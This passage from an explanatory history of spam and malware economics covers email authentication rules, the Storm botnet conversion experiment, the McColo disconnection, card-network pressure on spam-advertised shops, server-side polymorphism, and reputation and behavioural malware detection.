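Valimail, which sells email authentication services, reports Google's figures for the first year in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Unauthenticated messages fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, and the number of bulk senders following good practice rose by 50%. The fall implies that about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived that year, nearly 400 million a day. Google's figures measure authentication rather than spam, so the fall could also reflect spammers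 setting up their records correctly.

Direct evidence on spam is less precise. Kumaran wrote that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion messages a day, which agrees with the ten million a minute that Google gives elsewhere. In 2009, Hao and colleagues put spam at about 95% of all email, while Kaspersky put it at 45% for 2025. The two estimates come from different vantage points, and much of the fall may have happened for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as legitimate bulk mail growing or spammers earning less.

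Legitimate marketers noticed the change as well. According to the trade website MarTech, quoted in Forbes, open and click rates for marketing emails have dropped considerably, and the messages now reach only the inboxes of people who already engage with the brand.

### Who bears the cost

New and small senders have the most trouble reaching inboxes. In *Google SMTP acceptance policy*, Traylor (2008) asked other network operators for help with a recently registered domain. Gmail sent its mail straight to the spam folder, although the domain had a correct SPF record and was on no blocklist that Traylor could find. Under the current rules, Google enforces its requirements faster on new bulk domains than on established ones, and a domain that crosses the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Only bulk senders that meet every requirement can ask Google to look into a delivery problem.

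Authentication also interferes with forwarding. Many universities give graduates a permanent address that passes mail on to their current provider. An article in ACM Queue explains that such mail appears to come from the forwarding service, whose machine is not on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature usually survives simple forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer alters the signed text and breaks the signature. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the alignment test but requires them to carry ARC headers, in which the forwarder records the authentication results it saw. The receiving provider then has to decide which forwarders to trust.

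The providers defend the rules as basic hygiene. Kumaran wrote that many senders already met most of them and that unauthenticated bulk mail gave attackers somewhere to hide. Yahoo's Marcel Becker said that people deserve a safe inbox whichever provider they use. Buchheit, who created Gmail, had earlier defended reputation against a plan by five large American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that good senders could get the same result free, whereas fees would punish charities, start-ups and mailing lists. Hearn's defence was that user reports had ended the quarrels over blocklists by making spam "whatever our users say spam is".

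But a few companies collect most of the reports, so they also hold most of the records. A developer of the free filter SpamAssassin replied to Buchheit's post that the old DNS blocklists were still the only public source of reputation data. Singaraju and Kang designed a shared system that would give each organisation one vote, and those with poor reputations none, to keep out fake voters. Reputation systems also have a privacy problem. Hearn argued that they work only if the provider can examine all mail, wanted and unwanted, so end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the provider, would leave filters with almost no information.

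It is less certain whether good filtering requires a giant provider. In the 2019 discussion, Long said that Google's anti-spam staff had to grow much more slowly than its user base, but that entire operations focused on attacking Google because of its size. The operator of box67.com, a mail service for a few friends and family, replied that good filtering did not require size. The service had recognised 90% of legitimate mail by the sending domains' reputations and passed only the rest to an ordinary filter.

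## What spam earned, and what cutting off hosting and payment did, 2007–2012

Sender reputation made identities more expensive for spammers, but how much that hurt them depended on what a million messages earned. For years nobody had a sound measurement of this. A security specialist at IBM claimed that the Storm botnet alone was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". In 2003 the Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", had sold a herbal stimulant to 36 of every 100,000 recipients. Outsiders could find out roughly what spammers charged for delivery and what online pharmacies paid in commission. The conversion rate, the share of messages that led to a sale, was much harder to learn because it depended on how hundreds of millions of people responded.

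Between 2008 and 2012, researchers based mainly in San Diego and Berkeley measured that rate and then traced how customers' money reached the sellers. In those years, internet companies disconnected a host that several botnets relied on, and owners of well-known brands began using the card networks to close spammers' merchant accounts.

### Inside the Storm botnet

Kanich and colleagues decided that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer". They avoided sending any themselves by altering a small part of the spam that Storm was already sending. Storm had three layers. Its operators ran a few master servers, which issued instructions. Most infected computers were workers, which asked for instructions and sent the spam. Infected computers that could accept connections from outside became proxies, which relayed traffic between workers and master servers. The researchers deliberately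 infected eight machines in their own laboratory, and these became proxies. The experiment then worked as follows:

1. A worker asked one of the eight proxies for work, and a master server sent back the usual template, word lists and addresses.
2. The researchers' software intercepted this reply and replaced the spammers' web links with links to sites the researchers ran. In pharmacy spam, it also added a code to each link that identified the individual message.
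3. The software added test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo, Hotmail and elsewhere to the end of the address list.
4. The worker sent the spam and reported which deliveries had succeeded. The software deleted the test accounts from the report so that Storm's operators would not notice them.
5. Anyone who followed a link reached a harmless imitation of the spammers' site.

The imitation pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping cart, but the "Checkout" button led to an error page. The researchers counted each click on it as a sale. Storm's other main campaigns invited people to view an electronic postcard and told them they had to download a program to see it, which was actually Storm itself. The researchers substituted a program that only sent a short signal to their server and stopped, and they counted each signal as an infection.

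The researchers argued that their experiment could only reduce harm. Workers switched to other proxies when one failed, so the same people would have received the same spam without the experiment, and those who clicked were safer because of it.

Security companies run programs that follow the links in spam, and these programs made 87% of the requests to the imitation pharmacy, not counting requests for images. The researchers excluded them by looking for signs such as a single machine using the codes from several messages. The table shows what remained after this exclusion for three campaigns in March and April 2008, which together covered 469.9 million messages.

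| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 38.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million messages, while the postcard campaigns infected one machine for roughly every 230,000. About one in 12 visitors to the postcard sites ran the program, but only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy pills. Storm's operators could therefore replace lost machines easily. The researchers estimated that the postcard campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines to the botnet a day.

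About three-quarters of the messages never got past the receiving mail server, either because the address did not exist or because the server refused the connection. Spam filters stopped nearly all the rest at the large providers. Of the pharmacy messages sent to the test accounts, 0.00683% (about 7 in 100,000) reached the inbox at Gmail, 0.00173% at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 0.131%. The researchers warned against ranking the services by these figures, since they came from one campaign over a few weeks.

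Blocklists also worked quickly. Of the workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on a widely used blocklist. Most of these were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive instructions, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half.

Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses, however. The researchers found that many smaller domains, which together received a substantial share of the spam, seemed to have no effective filter. Filters also did not stop people who were looking for the product. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a later survey of online crime by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, cites a finding that 20% to 40% of the revenue from pharmacy spam came from customers who opened their spam folder and clicked on a link there.

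### What 28 sales could pay for

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, or a little under $100 each, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. On that basis, the whole botnet's pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At the higher rate, it would bring in about $3.5 million a year, which is substantial but far below millions of dollars a day.

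A spammer who hired someone else to send the mail would have lost money. At the retail price of just under $80 per million messages, delivering the campaign would have cost between $25,000 and about $27,800, ten times what it brought in. By then most spammers were also sharing their revenue. They worked as affiliates, independent advertisers who earned a commission from an affiliate programme that ran the shop, took the payments and shipped the goods. If the two sides split the revenue equally, the sender would have received $1,366 and would have broken even only if delivery cost about $4 per million, a twentieth of the retail price.

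Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so somebody was presumably making money from it. The researchers concluded that the botnet's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not pay the retail price for sending spam. The pharmacy and postcard campaigns targeted almost identical mixes of email providers, and both used addresses stolen from infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns, which it may have sent for paying customers, showed neither pattern. For operators who owned the botnet, the main expense would have been writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers. They found this somewhat encouraging, because if only a team that ran both the botnet and the advertising could profit from spam, and only by a small margin, further defences might make it unprofitable.

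Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and the researchers cautioned against applying the rate elsewhere. By standard statistical methods, the count is consistent with a true average of about 19 to 40. Even with 40 sales, delivery would have had to be 14 times cheaper for a hired campaign to break even. Some people who clicked "Checkout" might not have completed the payment, which would lower the estimate. Repeat orders would raise it, but later research on one pharmacy business put them at about 30% of sales, far too few to make up a twentyfold difference.

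### The McColo disconnection

McColo, a company in San Jose, California, rented servers to customers including fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images and the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs of the Washington Post presented evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, and both withdrew their service on 11 November. The infected computers were still running, but they no longer received spam templates or recipient addresses, and worldwide spam fell immediately.

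Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put it at about 60% and attributed much of the disagreement to where people measured. For example, a provider might receive 1,000 spam messages an hour, 800 of them from botnets. If botnet messages drop to 200 and the rest stay the same, attempted deliveries fall by 60%. But if the provider's blocklist stops 90% of botnet mail and none of the rest, the number that get past it falls only from 280 to 220, or 21%. A company that counted spam after the blocklist would have seen a much smaller fall than one that counted every attempt.

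Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined this effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Like most providers, it ran simple checks before passing mail to a content filter that needed more computing power. One check, used for some customers, rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. This check alone removed 900,000 messages on busy days before McColo was disconnected, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Mail from senders on a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

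Much of the spam that disappeared was the kind that low-computation checks already caught, but the evidence does not show that all of it was. Before the disconnection, those checks stopped 32% to 56% of the provider's spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they stopped a steadier 43% or so, near the middle of the earlier range, and the provider's content filter had much less spam to process. The two checks whose workload fell most applied to only a few of the provider's customers, and the blocklist figures covered only the first half of November.

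McColo's customers began to recover almost at once. On 15 November the company found a reseller that connected it to the Swedish-Finnish network Telia. Telia cut the link within hours, but in that time the botnets started sending again. *Spam levels bounce back* (Martin, 2008) reports that two weeks after the original disconnection, the email security company IronPort put spam at less than half its former level, while its competitor MessageLabs put it at about two-thirds.

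Spam then recovered at different rates in different places. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, found that spam at one research network had almost returned to its old level by April 2009. At a medium-sized company in Tokyo, it was still at about half its peak more than four months after the disconnection, and the company's network operator reported that it remained lower in early May.

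Mori and colleagues also followed a single botnet, Srizbi, through the disconnection. They could recognise its mail whatever the text because the program's own networking code opened connections with an unusual combination of settings. To estimate Srizbi's size, they compared the infected machines that sent mail to the Tokyo company with those that sent mail to the University of Wisconsin. If one site sees 100,000 machines in a day, the other sees 150,000 and 60,000 appear at both, the total is probably about 100,000 × 150,000 / 60,000, or 250,000, assuming the botnet chooses its targets at random. This method gave an estimate of 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day for April 2008.

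Srizbi sent between 30% and 45% of the spam the Tokyo company received before the disconnection, and between 2% and 8% early in 2009. The established version of the program disappeared for good on the day McColo went offline. A newer version, which had appeared in late October, returned about two weeks later but never became as widespread. Microsoft may have helped hold it back by adding Srizbi to its malware removal tool in February 2009. The disconnection destroyed most of one of the largest spam networks in the world, but the total volume of spam recovered because Srizbi's customers moved to other botnets.

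### Three banks

A spammer who could rebuild a botnet still had to collect payment. When a customer pays online by card, the shop passes the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank, which requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. To take cards, a shop therefore needs a merchant account with an acquiring bank that belongs to the network.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the link in the message to the bank that received the money. Between August and October 2010 they collected 969 million links from spam feeds and from infected computers they kept under observation. Their software visited the domains behind 98% of these links and grouped pages with similar content. About 365 million of the links led to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software, and nearly all of those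 shops belonged to just 45 affiliate programmes or shop brands.

The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. The shops' banks requested authorisation for 76 of them, which let the researchers identify 13 acquiring banks from the card issuer's records. Of the 76 payments, 56 went through, and 49 of those orders arrived. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the programmes advertised in more than 95% of the spam. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone accounted for over 60%.

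Other parts of the business were also concentrated. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the domains. But a seller could replace a domain or a web host much more easily than it could replace a bank.

| What the seller loses | Supply of alternatives | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk, and a few minutes |
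| Web host | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | $5 to $10 per thousand hijacked computers in Asia, about $200 per thousand in the West; from $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Merchant account | The few banks that knowingly accept such shops | Set-up fees, a wait of at least five days and often weeks, and possibly the money the old bank was holding |

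The last item could be large. A customer can dispute a card payment months later, and the acquiring bank is liable if the shop has vanished. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a programme took $1 million a month and its bank held back 10% for 180 days, the bank would be holding about $600,000 at any time. The programme could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

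The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks, but all except one of the banks they moved to were already on the researchers' list, which supports the idea that few banks would take such business. Early in 2011 several of the largest pharmacy programmes moved together from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, and the Latvian bank DnB Nord closed virtually all its accounts of this kind. Two of the three banks had lost much of their role within months, but the programmes did not depend on any particular bank and were still taking orders.

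Levchenko and colleagues thought pressing the acquiring banks one at a time would be slow, partly because the sales might not be illegal in the banks' countries. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to any bank known to serve spam-advertised shops. The list of banks could stay up to date because a few test purchases could identify a new bank faster than a seller could open an account there. American issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

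### Complaints to Visa

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. That September the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, an association of brand owners, announced a system for members to report infringing websites. A brand owner could have someone buy its product from a spam-advertised shop, use the card record to identify the merchant account, and complain to Visa. Visa then told the acquiring bank to act or face escalating fines.

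For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues made purchases throughout this period. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of pirated software, and completed 429 of them, through 30 banks. They also obtained the details and dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners, so they could compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that did not.

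All but a handful of the merchant accounts that drew complaints stopped appearing in the researchers' purchases within 30 days. A merchant account left alone can last for years. One pharmacy programme had used the same Latvian account for over a year, and Amazon charged one of the researchers through the same account it had used two years earlier.

Closing an account matters much less if the seller opens another. The researchers looked at what happened when they next ordered from a programme after one of its accounts had stopped being used, for whatever reason.

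| Result of the next order | Accounts without complaints (185) | Accounts with complaints (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Failed | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints made sellers much more likely to change banks, but hardly affected whether they could take an order. Ten of the 48 accounts with complaints failed, compared with nine expected at the ordinary rate. Among pharmacies, the failure rate was lower after complaints, at 13% compared with 18%. Among software sellers, it rose from 18% to 38%, but that was six failures out of 16 instead of the expected three. With so few accounts, chance could explain much of either difference. Some failures may also have occurred because a shop suspected the researchers of making test purchases, not because it had lost its bank.

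McCoy and colleagues also based their case for complaints on other evidence. The table omits the cost of moving to a new bank, which could mean weeks of lost sales and, in many cases, more than $1 million in forfeited holdbacks. The campaign against pirated software had also gone further than the failure rate suggests. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about the merchant accounts of every programme that sold pirated software, including new accounts as they opened. OEMPay, one of these programmes, told its affiliates that month that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software, and reported a week later that all such programmes had closed.

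That was an exaggeration, since at least two survived by dropping the company's products and selling pirated copies of other brands. But the researchers argued that the campaign was so effective because it was persistent. A bank or payment broker that specialises in risky clients might accept one likely to bring an occasional fine, but it has no reason to accept one that will bring complaints as soon as the account opens. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, far less than the seller stood to lose. The researchers concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises the sellers' costs but does not persuade them to stop.

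The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and brand owners had pursued it less thoroughly, but it also came under strain. A pharmacy programme manager quoted by Krebs on Security (2012) said that since November 2011 Visa had been imposing fines of $25,000 for each website selling branded drugs such as Viagra, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stefan Savage, a co-author of "Priceless", wrote in the comments on the article that a pharmacy programme kept only 10% to 20% of its revenue as profit, and that banks had roughly doubled the percentage they charged new pharmacy accounts. An increase from 10% to 20% of sales, for example, would take at least half of that profit and possibly all. Savage added that two of the pharmacy programmes in the study had essentially shut down.

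### How sellers evaded the complaints

**Miscoded sales.** Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacies' transactions were coded correctly, because Visa imposes heavy fines for false codes. Once Visa classified pharmacies as high-risk, the sellers began labelling sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by mid-2012 close to 70% of transactions carried the wrong code. One seller of pirated software took payments through the merchant account of a car rental agency in Spain. Miscoding breaks the card networks' rules whatever the product, and many banks closed miscoded accounts as soon as they learned of them.

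A complaint required a test purchase, so the shops tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders at some point during the study. Some asked for scans of a driving licence or a prescription, and others refused cards from particular banks or sold only to existing customers. McCoy and colleagues had to get cards from several issuers to continue. But screening also turned away real customers. After RxPayouts started asking new customers for photo identification in January 2012, one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

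Only a brand's owner can complain that a shop is infringing it, so in 2012 several pharmacy programmes began selling drugs under their generic names, such as sildenafil for Viagra and tadalafil for Cialis. Their operators told affiliates that this would protect the merchant accounts. McCoy and colleagues were unsure this would work, since the card networks might also be able to act on patent violations, and customers might not recognise the names.

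**Other ways to pay.** Sellers who lost their card accounts tried Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success. Cards had brought in over 95% of one large pharmacy's revenue. Savage estimated that sales fell tenfold without cards, because American customers, who were most of the market, would not use an unfamiliar payment method to buy something they could do without.

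Screening eventually became a business of its own. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described payment companies that handled cards for sellers of counterfeit goods, filtered out suspected test purchases and shared blocklists of the buyers.

### Other ways to make money

Savage noted two exceptions to the rule that customers would not switch from cards to another way of paying. People would take more trouble to buy something they wanted badly, such as the painkiller oxycodone, or to escape a situation that frightened them. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files or computer and demands payment to unlock them, relies on that fear.

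Fake antivirus software, a fraud that relied on card payments, displayed false warnings of infection and charged $60 to $80 to clean the computer. About 2.2% of the people who saw the warnings paid, and some of the largest programmes took $130 million between 2008 and 2010. According to Thomas and colleagues, the business stopped abruptly in 2011, when banks, police and security researchers froze its payments and dismantled the botnet that distributed it. Ransomware took its place in 2012 and 2013. The best-known example, CryptoLocker, encrypted victims' files and demanded $100 to $400 in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so there was no acquiring bank to complain to.

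The timing suggests that pressure on card payments helped push criminals towards ransomware, but Bitcoin was also becoming easier to use, and the two effects are hard to separate. Ransomware did not immediately replace the lost income. News reports put CryptoLocker's takings at about $3 million from over 500,000 victims before police and researchers intervened.

Other ways of making money were well established by 2011. Thomas and colleagues collected the estimates below, which are of revenue before costs. They warned that the industry and government figures may be too high, because nobody had published the methods behind them.

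| Source of income | Estimated revenue | Period | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-advertised pharmacies | $12–92 million | 2007–2010 | Researchers |
| Fake antivirus | $130 million | 2008–2010 | Researchers |
| Stock manipulation by one ring | $120 million | 2008–2013 | Industry or government |
| Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords | $70 million | 2009–2010 | Industry or government |
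| ZeroAccess, a botnet that faked clicks on advertisements | $36 million | 2013 | Researchers |
| Imitation luxury goods, one supplier | $68 million | 2013–2014 | Researchers |
| CryptoLocker | $3 million | 2013–2014 | Industry or government |

Several of these schemes never asked the victim for a card payment. Stock manipulators made their money on the stock market by buying cheap shares, sending spam recommending them and selling when the price rose. Operators of click-fraud botnets collected from advertising networks. Thieves who stole cards or banking passwords already had access to money, but they had to turn it quickly into something they could keep because banks can reverse fraudulent payments. Some hired people to withdraw cash or forward parcels. Others used stolen cards to rent cloud computers and mine cryptocurrency, which they still had after the card payment was reversed.

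## New malware for every victim: reputation and behavioural detection, 2006–2026

Botnets, fake antivirus programs and ransomware earned money only if their operators could get new programs past the scanners on victims' computers. Security companies call all harmful programs malware, whether or not they copy themselves as viruses do. Most of the profitable kinds did not need to copy themselves, because their operators emailed people links to programs on web servers. From about 2006, some operators kept the mutation engine on the server too.

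### The Storm worm

In server-side polymorphism, the attacker's server generates a new variant for each download, or every few minutes, so the generator never reaches the victim's computer. An early example was the Storm worm, which built the botnet whose pharmacy spam Kanich and colleagues intercepted. Bureau and Lee (2007) recount in *Malware storms* that its operators first sent it as an email attachment, in one case disguised as a video of Saddam Hussein's execution. Many companies filtered out attached programs, which may be why the operators switched to links in mid-2007, first to supposed greeting cards and later to free arcade games.

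A program on a web server is easy to replace. Schneier (2007), in *The Storm Worm*, reported that Storm's program changed about every 30 minutes. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Storm of the Day (Welcome Member)* (2007), only 14 of 32 scanners flagged a copy from 21 August, some only as suspicious, though some of those that missed it may have been running without their heuristics. According to Computerwoche's *RSA*, Storm had more than 40,000 variants, and a variant had often stopped circulating before its signature appeared.

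Researchers beat the Mutation Engine of 1992 by taking it apart to learn what it could and could not produce. Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* points out that researchers cannot reach an engine that stays on the criminals' server. They can download and compare the malware it produces, but a rule that fits a thousand samples may fail on the next one if the operators have changed the engine. Even downloading was risky, because the Storm botnet's operators directed floods of traffic at addresses that made too many requests.

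Generic decryption still worked in principle, because a downloaded program has to unpack itself before it can run. Storm's operators tried to block it too. In August 2007 their program began calling obscure Windows functions and using the results to decode itself. Some emulators did not implement those functions and returned zero, so the program decoded into nonsense and the scanner found nothing. Even when an emulator decoded a variant from early 2007, it found only an updating mechanism, because the operators sent the spamming code later, when they needed it.

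Storm was easier to recognise by its network traffic. Infected computers found their updates through a file-sharing network, and for over four weeks Bureau and Lee used the same network to collect new variants as they came out. The operators then changed the system, and in October 2007 they began scrambling the messages with a fixed key. This made infected computers easier to find, because only they answered scrambled messages.

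Criminals have kept rapidly changing their malware. Microsoft's *Insights from one year of tracking a polymorphic threat* (2019) describes Dexphot, which the company found in October 2018 trying to install files on thousands of devices. The files changed every 20 to 30 minutes.

### What sample counts measure

The table combines two series of counts of new malicious files, one from the antivirus company Kaspersky and one from the German testing laboratory AV-TEST. The Kaspersky figures come from Kaspersky (2014), Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) and, for 2026, CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). The AV-TEST figures come from its *Current risk scenario*, *Heightened threat scenario* (2019) and *Malware*, and the latest one includes unwanted programs such as some advertising software.

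| Year | Kaspersky: malicious files a day | AV-TEST: new programs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 200,000 | |
| 2013 | 315,000 | |
| 2014 | 325,000 | |
| 2015 | | 394,000 |
| 2017 | | 337,000 |
| 2018 | | 377,000 |
| 2022 | | over 450,000 |
| 2025 | 500,000 | |
| 2026 | 522,000 | |

AV-TEST has given the same figure of 450,000 since at least July 2022, so it is not a current count. Kaspersky's count grew by more than half from 2012 to 2013 but by only about 4% a year from 2014 to 2025, although variants were almost free to produce throughout.

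These figures greatly overstate the number of distinct threats. Suppose 10,000 people download the same malicious program in a day, and a security company sees every download. If the server changes the file every 30 minutes, the company counts 48 new files. If the server changes it for each download, the company counts 10,000, though the victims and the damage are the same. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) reports that about 96% of the malware files the product blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. AV-TEST's *Cyber incidents for the year 2025 in numbers* (2026) records 1,119 ransomware attacks in and around Europe that year. AV-TEST warns that its monitoring may miss incidents, but even a large undercount would leave attacks far rarer than new malware files.

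The counts are a better guide to the defenders' workload. In 2014 Kaspersky processed more than 1.6 million different files a day, about one in five of them dangerous. Examining each file by hand for ten minutes would have taken about 270,000 hours, a day's work for 33,000 people.

### Judging a file by the machines that have it

Symantec released nearly 1.8 million signatures in 2008, about 4,900 a day, and still missed malware that criminals had altered for one or a few victims. Its engineers therefore looked for evidence outside the file. Since 2007 tens of millions of customers had volunteered anonymous records of which programs were on their computers. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) used those records to give every file a reputation.

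They represented the records as a graph, a network of points and links. About 48 million points stood for machines and 903 million for files, with a link wherever a machine had a file, 37 billion links in all. Polonium then worked as follows:

1. It gave each machine a score between 0 and 1, using a secret formula based on how people used the machine and how it behaved.
2. It gave each file a starting probability of being good. This was 99% for files that Symantec's experts knew to be good and 1% for known malware. For unknown files, it was higher the more machines had the file.
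3. It adjusted each file's probability according to the scores of the machines that had it.
4. It recalculated the machines' scores from their files and returned to step 3, stopping when it no longer caught more malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

Step 3 resembles the word filter that multiplies a ratio for each word. If p is the probability that a machine is good, that machine multiplies the odds that its file is good by

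(0.501 × p + 0.499 × (1 − p)) / (0.499 × p + 0.501 × (1 − p))

The numbers 0.501 and 0.499 are nearly equal because one machine is weak evidence. For a machine with p = 0.9 (an invented value), the ratio is 0.5008 / 0.4992, or about 1.0032. A thousand such machines multiply the odds by about 25, but three raise them by only 1%. The method therefore provides little evidence about rare files.

Chau and colleagues tested Polonium on known files that they had left out of the calculation. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 87.1% of the malware among files found on at least four machines, and 93.9% among those on at least 32. For files on two or three machines it caught 48%, which they considered too low to use. They excluded files found on only one machine, which made up about 850 million of the 903 million. Polonium also could not have kept up with Storm, because each round of calculation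 took about three hours, and in that time a server that changed its file every 30 minutes would have produced six variants.

A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a product working alone, but Symantec used Polonium alongside other methods that could correct its mistakes. In a separate check on files that customers were encountering, Symantec's experts found that Polonium raised the detection rate of those methods by 10 percentage points. By September 2010, Polonium was serving 120 million people.

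### Why a unique file became suspect

A file that nobody had seen before had an advantage against signature detection because no list contained it. A reputation system has no record of such a file either, but it can treat that as grounds for suspicion. Chau and colleagues suggested classing a file as "unknown" until about five machines had reported it. A criminal who makes a new variant for every victim therefore ensures that each one stays unknown.

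Across all files, being found on only one machine is weak evidence that a file is malicious. About 94% of all the files in Symantec's data were on one machine, nearly the same share as Microsoft later found for malware alone. Many of the harmless ones were programs that Windows had rebuilt for a particular machine. Uniqueness is much stronger evidence about a newly downloaded file, because most legitimate downloads are copies of popular programs.

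Suppose, using invented figures, that customers download a million programs, 10,000 of them malicious, and that 90% of the malicious downloads and 0.5% of the harmless ones are unique. The unique downloads then include 9,000 malicious programs and 4,950 harmless ones, so about two in three are malicious, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. Blocking every unique file would stop most of the malware but also 4,950 harmless programs, so defenders use rarity mainly as a reason to inspect a file more closely.

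Microsoft's 2017 article describes a customer who clicked on a fake font update from a hacked website and received a new variant of the ransomware Spora. The antivirus program didn't recognise the file but flagged it as suspicious, so it stopped the file from running and queried Microsoft's servers. The servers requested a copy, which took two seconds to arrive. A classifier put the chance of malware above 95%, and the servers sent a new signature to the customer's computer, which removed the file eight seconds after the first query. If the servers had not answered within the default limit of ten seconds, the file would have run.

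Microsoft chose this case as an example of success. The new signature also protected every other customer against that exact file, but most malware files are never seen again. To protect the next target, the classifier had to recognise a different variant by its resemblance to earlier malware.

Symantec's later work used other relationships between files. *Guilt by Association* extended the approach to 119 million machines and 10.1 billion files. *Dropper Effect* studied programs that download other programs, and mapped what each one had brought onto a computer. Criminals often spread these downloads out to avoid attention, but long delays were themselves a sign of malware. Almost 88% of the maps that averaged more than a day and a half between downloads were malicious.

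### New software and code signing

An honest developer's new program also starts out unique, and so does every new version. From 2011 Microsoft's browser warned users about programs that few people had downloaded. A large company's update soon gets enough downloads to avoid the warning, but a small developer's program may never get them, partly because the warning discourages people from running it.

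Code signing lets a new program benefit from its publisher's reputation. The developer buys a certificate, typically for a few hundred dollars a year, from a certificate authority, a company that checks the developer's identity. The developer signs each release with a private key, and Windows can then verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Reputation can attach to the signer, so a new version doesn't have to start without any. DKIM did the same for email by attaching reputation to a domain instead of a message.

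The weakness is also similar, because a stolen key comes with its owner's reputation. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers. A criminal with a key can keep signing new variants at no cost until the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Criminals have also set up companies to buy their own certificates. In 2020 intruders did without a key by inserting their code into the software of SolarWinds, a maker of network management tools. The company signed the software and sent it to about 18,000 customers as an ordinary update.

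Since June 2023, certificate authorities have required developers to keep signing keys in hardware devices that block copying. A thief now has to steal the device or control a computer that can use it.

### Watching one ransomware infection

Malware has to do something on the victim's computer, whatever its file looks like, so security companies run suspect files in a sandbox, a closed-off and usually simulated computer, and record what the files do. Sandboxes run on the companies' own servers, so they can run a file for minutes, while a scanner has only fractions of a second to check it.

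Some malware does nothing harmful if it finds signs of a simulated machine, or waits until the test is likely to be over. Dark Reading's *Firms, researchers seek better ways to detect evasive threats* described such tricks as increasingly common but far from standard. Many businesses run their ordinary servers on simulated machines, so malware that refuses to run on those loses potential victims.

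Monitoring the customer's computer avoids this problem because the malware has to act there to do harm. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes small models that run on the customer's computer, some of which analyse behaviour. In a typical ransomware infection, a monitor could see the actions below, but harmless programs also perform each of them.

| What the ransomware does | Harmless programs that do the same |
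|---|---|
| Starts from an email attachment | A company's own spreadsheet tools |
| Deletes the older copies of files that Windows keeps for recovery | Disk clean-up and backup tools |
| Rewrites hundreds of documents as random-looking data | Compression and encryption tools |
| Renames the documents | Photo organisers |
| Leaves a text file demanding payment in each folder | Installers that leave a "read me" file |

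Combining these signs keeps false positives down. Suppose a company's computers run a million harmless programs a day, of which one in 1,000 rewrites many files and one in 10,000 deletes recovery copies. An alarm for rewriting would go off 1,000 times a day, and one for deletion 100 times. If the two actions were independent, only one program in ten million would do both, so an alarm that required both would go off falsely once every ten days. The actions aren't independent, since a backup tool might do both, but an administrator can exempt that tool by name.

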